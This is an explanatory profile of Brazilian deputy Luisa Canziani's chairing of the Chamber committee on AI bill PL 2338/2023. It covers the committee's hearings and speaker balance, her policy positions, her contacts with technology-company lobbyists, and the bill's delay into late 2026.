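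The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each class. Congresso em Foco (2025) listed the classes as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. The bill would ban unacceptable-risk systems, such as those that induce discriminatory behaviour. People affected by a high-risk system's decision could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate a national system of regulators. Fines could reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation. Developers would also have to pay copyright owners for works used to train their models.

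The woman whose bank wrongly refused her a loan would have stronger rights under PL 2338/2023 than under Canziani's 2021 text, provided the bank's model counted as high-risk. She could find out why the bank refused her in particular and ask for a person to review the decision. Regulators could fine the bank if it ignored her.

### How she became chair

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, created the committee by an act published on 6 May 2025. He also chose the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, although the committee's chair normally makes that choice. Ribeiro had been the rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform. Two weeks before the committee first met, Congresso em Foco reported that Canziani would be its chair.

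The members then elected her unanimously on 20 May, according to the Brownpipe company blog post *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação da inteligência artificial*. The three vice-chairs came from across the political spectrum: Adriana Ventura of the free-market party Novo, Reginaldo Lopes of the PT and Gustavo Gayer of the PL. Canziani's work on the 2021 bill and her year as chair of the science and technology committee made her an obvious candidate, though parties also bargain over such posts.

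Because Motta had picked the rapporteur, Canziani's influence lay mainly in the calendar and the hearings. Deputies filed requests to invite guests, and the committee sorted the guests into panels. At one hearing on generative AI and copyright, the chair gave each guest up to ten minutes and each deputy on the speakers' list three, according to a Câmara dos Deputados transcript. Canziani also publicly left the text to Ribeiro, telling Congresso em Foco that he was a conciliator who would improve the Senate's version, partly by making concessions on some points.

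### Who spoke at the hearings

The committee's work plan of 27 May (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) set out hearings from June to September, followed by Ribeiro's report and then a debate and vote in committee. It called for balanced panels with several points of view.

Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, followed the committee's twelve meetings for Data Privacy Brasil. The first dealt only with the work plan, so eleven had outside guests. Their session lists name 71 speakers:

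| Theme | Dates in 2025 | Private sector | Government | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of AI and models of regulation | 10 and 17 June | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fundamental rights | 8 July | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Governance | 6 August | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| National competitiveness | 12 August | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes | 19 and 26 August | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
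| Generative AI and copyright | 2 and 9 September | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Public services and critical infrastructure | 16 and 30 September | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | 21 | 14 | 12 |

(A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed.)

Rodrigues and colleagues report each sector's average share across the eleven sessions as 33.1% for the private sector, 27.7% for government, 21.6% for civil society and 15% for the technical and scientific community. These add up to only 97.4%. The average for the last group is actually 17.6%, which brings the total to 100% and leaves the order of the four unchanged.

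Some of the classifications are debatable. Conexis Brasil, which represents telecommunications companies, counts as civil society here, and so do the associations of record labels and book publishers. Moving these three to the private sector would raise its total from 24 to 27 speakers. Those speakers would not all represent the same interests. The labels and publishers wanted technology companies to pay for training data, and the original 24 included banks and insurers. Seven speakers came directly from large American technology companies: Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Some of the trade associations also represented such companies.

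Rodrigues and colleagues praised the committee for publishing its hearings in video and text, but concluded that the private sector had predominated, leaving universities and civil society underrepresented. The imbalance was worst in August, when no civil society speakers took part in the three sessions on competitiveness, infrastructure and sandboxes, where the cost of regulation to business was most at issue.

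Data Privacy Brasil also had a stake in the outcome. Its founder, Bruno Bioni, spoke on 10 June, and in September it sent the committee its proposals, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

Speakers disagreed about whether Brazil needed a new regulator or should strengthen ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency. Some wanted lighter rules for small towns and startups than for large federal bodies, while others feared that such differences would create legal uncertainty. Speakers also raised several ideas that the Senate had not debated, including public computing facilities for small companies and ethics committees for AI in health care.

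The committee moved on to regional seminars on 10 October. At the first, Canziani said the seminars would look at "success cases" of AI in Brazil. Luizianne Lins, another member, opened the one in Fortaleza on 24 November, according to Carneiro and Fernandes in *Informação Técnica*. Success cases show deputies what an overly strict law could put at risk, but to decide what the law should prevent, the committee also needed cases where AI had gone wrong.

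### What she wants from the law

Canziani gave her fullest account of the bill in the May 2025 interview with Congresso em Foco, before the hearings began. She thought the Senate had made progress, but wanted the Chamber to take a different approach.

She proposed debating AI sector by sector, with separate discussions of agriculture, health, industry, and commerce and services, and including the people who build and use it. This is reasonable in that software that guides a tractor raises different problems from software that reads a medical scan. But some problems are common to many sectors. A biased model can lead to someone being refused a loan, a job or an insurance policy, and in each case the person needs an explanation and a way to appeal. Organising the debate by industry also favours the companies with the most staff to send, which is the danger Rodrigues and colleagues saw in the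 hearings. Most of the 2025 hearings followed themes that cut across sectors. A hearing on agriculture was held in late October, according to *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*, an investigation by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos.

Her main worry about the Senate's risk rules was their cost. She said that small and medium-sized developers might not be able to comply with such a complex law. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more sales. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do, and a hiring tool from a ten-person startup can reject people unfairly just as a large company's can. Help with compliance would answer her concern better than a general exemption. Speakers at the hearings suggested one form of help, a seal of conformity designed for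 smaller firms.

She also questioned whether copyright belonged in an AI law, again because of what it might cost smaller developers. At the hearings, music and publishing groups wanted to keep the Senate's chapter and to have developers pay for the works they train on. Most technology companies replied that they could not license so many works in advance. They preferred to let owners opt out electronically, or to pay only for commercial use of what a model produces.

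The best argument against removing the chapter is that developers could keep training on Brazilian works without paying while Congress worked on a separate law. Canziani's 2021 text also included a copyright clause, so she has not always thought copyright out of place in an AI bill.

On liability, she preferred to rely on existing law, and the Senate's text is closer to this than the interview suggests. It leaves consumers under the consumer code and most other victims under the Civil Code, but requires judges to shift the burden of proof in some cases where the victim is at a disadvantage. This matters most to people who are not customers of the company that harmed them. For example, someone wrongly identified by a facial recognition system can sue under existing law, but may have to prove fault in software that only the company can inspect, which is not always practical.

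Canziani was firmest about digital platforms. She ruled out using the AI bill to regulate social networks, and said that under her chairmanship it would not be a shortcut for settling disputes on which deputies could not agree. This was tactically wise, because an earlier disinformation bill, known as the fake news bill, had collapsed in the Chamber in 2023, and adding its subject to the AI bill could have made that fail too. But the two subjects are hard to separate, because people mostly encounter deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on social networks. Her committee's own hearings covered the integrity of information and digital crimes against women.

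### Jobs, and the risks she names

When Congresso em Foco asked about unemployment, Canziani said that people should stop treating technology and human beings as rivals. She recalled the head of Stanford's department of medicine telling her that in the future AI would help with diagnosis and records, and doctors would regain the personal contact they once had with patients. She also praised Hand Talk, an app that translates phrases into Brazilian Sign Language, as an example of AI that includes more people.

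Both examples are about what users gain. A doctor who spends less time on records still has a job, but a clerk whose whole job is keeping records may not. Sign-language interpreters also do some of the work that Hand Talk automates. Digital literacy, her main answer on jobs, would help workers who can move to new tasks more than those whose jobs disappear.

Her later writing is hard to reconcile with the idea of a partnership. In late 2025, she and André Godoy of the development association ABDE wrote an article for the news site Jota comparing resistance to AI with the scepticism of the Industrial Revolution. Aos Fatos quotes them as writing that AI "already occupies spaces once reserved exclusively for human cognition" and that nobody can stop its advance. If that is right, workers may need more protection than training alone can give.

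Canziani is most concrete about the risks to Brazil's place in the AI industry. She fears that the country will be left off "the map of AI in the world", that the law will be too rigid or soon out of date, and that small developers will drop out. The first fear has some basis. According to a Câmara dos Deputados summary of the committee's eleventh meeting, one speaker said that the United States had produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and China 15. Canziani accepts that the law should reduce the harms of AI, but she mentions data protection and cybersecurity mostly to point out that the LGPD already helps with them.

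She did not mention frontier models (the most capable AI systems) or the possibility that people could lose control of them, and Congresso em Foco did not ask about either. The hearings came closest to the subject when some speakers proposed separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products built on them, comparing the model to an engine and the product to a car. These speakers were concerned with how to assign risks and responsibility, not with whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

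### Her links to technology companies

Technology companies lobby heavily in Brasília. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) reported that 15 of them employed 75 government-relations professionals, two-thirds of whom had previously worked in public bodies. Aos Fatos used the Chamber's entry records to count at least 83 visits by lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between 20 May and October 2025. Their destinations included the offices of 15 committee members. The number of meetings may be higher, since visitors can move freely once inside.

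Aos Fatos reports one visit to Canziani's own office, by an IBM employee on 16 June 2025. At a hearing that September, IBM argued for looser risk rules than the Senate's. Canziani used to lead the Digital Front, a parliamentary group close to technology companies, and the president of Google Brazil gave the speech at its launch. On a visit to a Google site in the United States, she posted a video praising the company and calling one of its employees a friend. Google and IBM are also partners of Paraná's state secretariat for AI, which her father headed when Aos Fatos published its investigation.

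In September 2025 she travelled to the United States with Ribeiro, Ventura and other deputies to discuss AI with technology companies. She, Ribeiro and Ventura posed for a photograph with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Canziani wrote on social media that the Chamber had not paid for her trip, but did not say who had. She later told Aos Fatos that the Free Market Parliamentary Front, which organised the trip, had covered the cost, but her answer did not explain where the front got the money.

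She also denied that lobbying had affected her views or the direction of the committee. She said her office met with everyone who asked, including workers, academics and civil society.

Aos Fatos concluded that committee members had acted in favour of technology companies after meeting their lobbyists. The evidence is stronger for other members than for Canziani. Ventura, for example, argued for looser rules on AI in policing on the day she met OpenAI's chief economist. No similar evidence links any of Canziani's decisions as chair to a meeting. She had preferred light regulation since at least 2021, long before the visits that Aos Fatos counted, so she may already have agreed with the companies. Regular access still matters even when it changes nobody's mind, because it affects which problems a legislator hears about most. One civil society representative complained to Aos Fatos that lobbyists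 were there every week, while groups like theirs could afford to go only once.

*Os candidatos das Big Techs nas eleições 2026* (Melo, 2026), published six days before the 2026 election, surveys politicians whose positions matched Big Tech companies' interests. It opens with a woman in Congress asking why anyone should regulate AI, but does not name her there. She may not be Canziani, who has said that the law should limit AI's harms.

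### Why the Chamber had not voted

Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report in December 2025, but it did not appear. Aos Fatos, citing Jota, attributed this to a lack of political momentum. Canziani then said the text should come up in the first half of 2026.

That forecast was also wrong. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk first to the Senate, which would have the final say.

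Ribeiro was also trying to limit the bill's scope. Canziani had spoken of Brazil's clean energy as an attraction for data centres, but on 17 June Ribeiro said he did not intend to add tax breaks for them to the AI bill. The Senate already had a separate bill on the subject, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*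 (2026). Canziani lost her seat in the election on 4 October.

The bill had still not moved by 23 November, when Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blamed a group of deputies allied with technology companies. In his account, they wanted to delay the vote as long as possible and then weaken the text, leaving the hard questions to later regulation. He does not name Canziani, and the tactics he details concern a different bill, on competition in digital markets.

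Ribeiro and Motta appear more responsible for the delay than Canziani. A committee chair cannot put a report to a vote until the rapporteur, in this case Ribeiro, delivers it, and Motta controls the agenda of the full Chamber. The hearings, which were her part of the work, ended on time.

The Chamber's ordinary session runs until 22 December 2026. Special committees end with the legislature on 31 January 2027, so Canziani's will end with her term if it has not finished its work. The bill will remain active because the Chamber does not shelve bills from the Senate when a legislature ends. The deputies who take office in February could set up a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor under an urgency motion.
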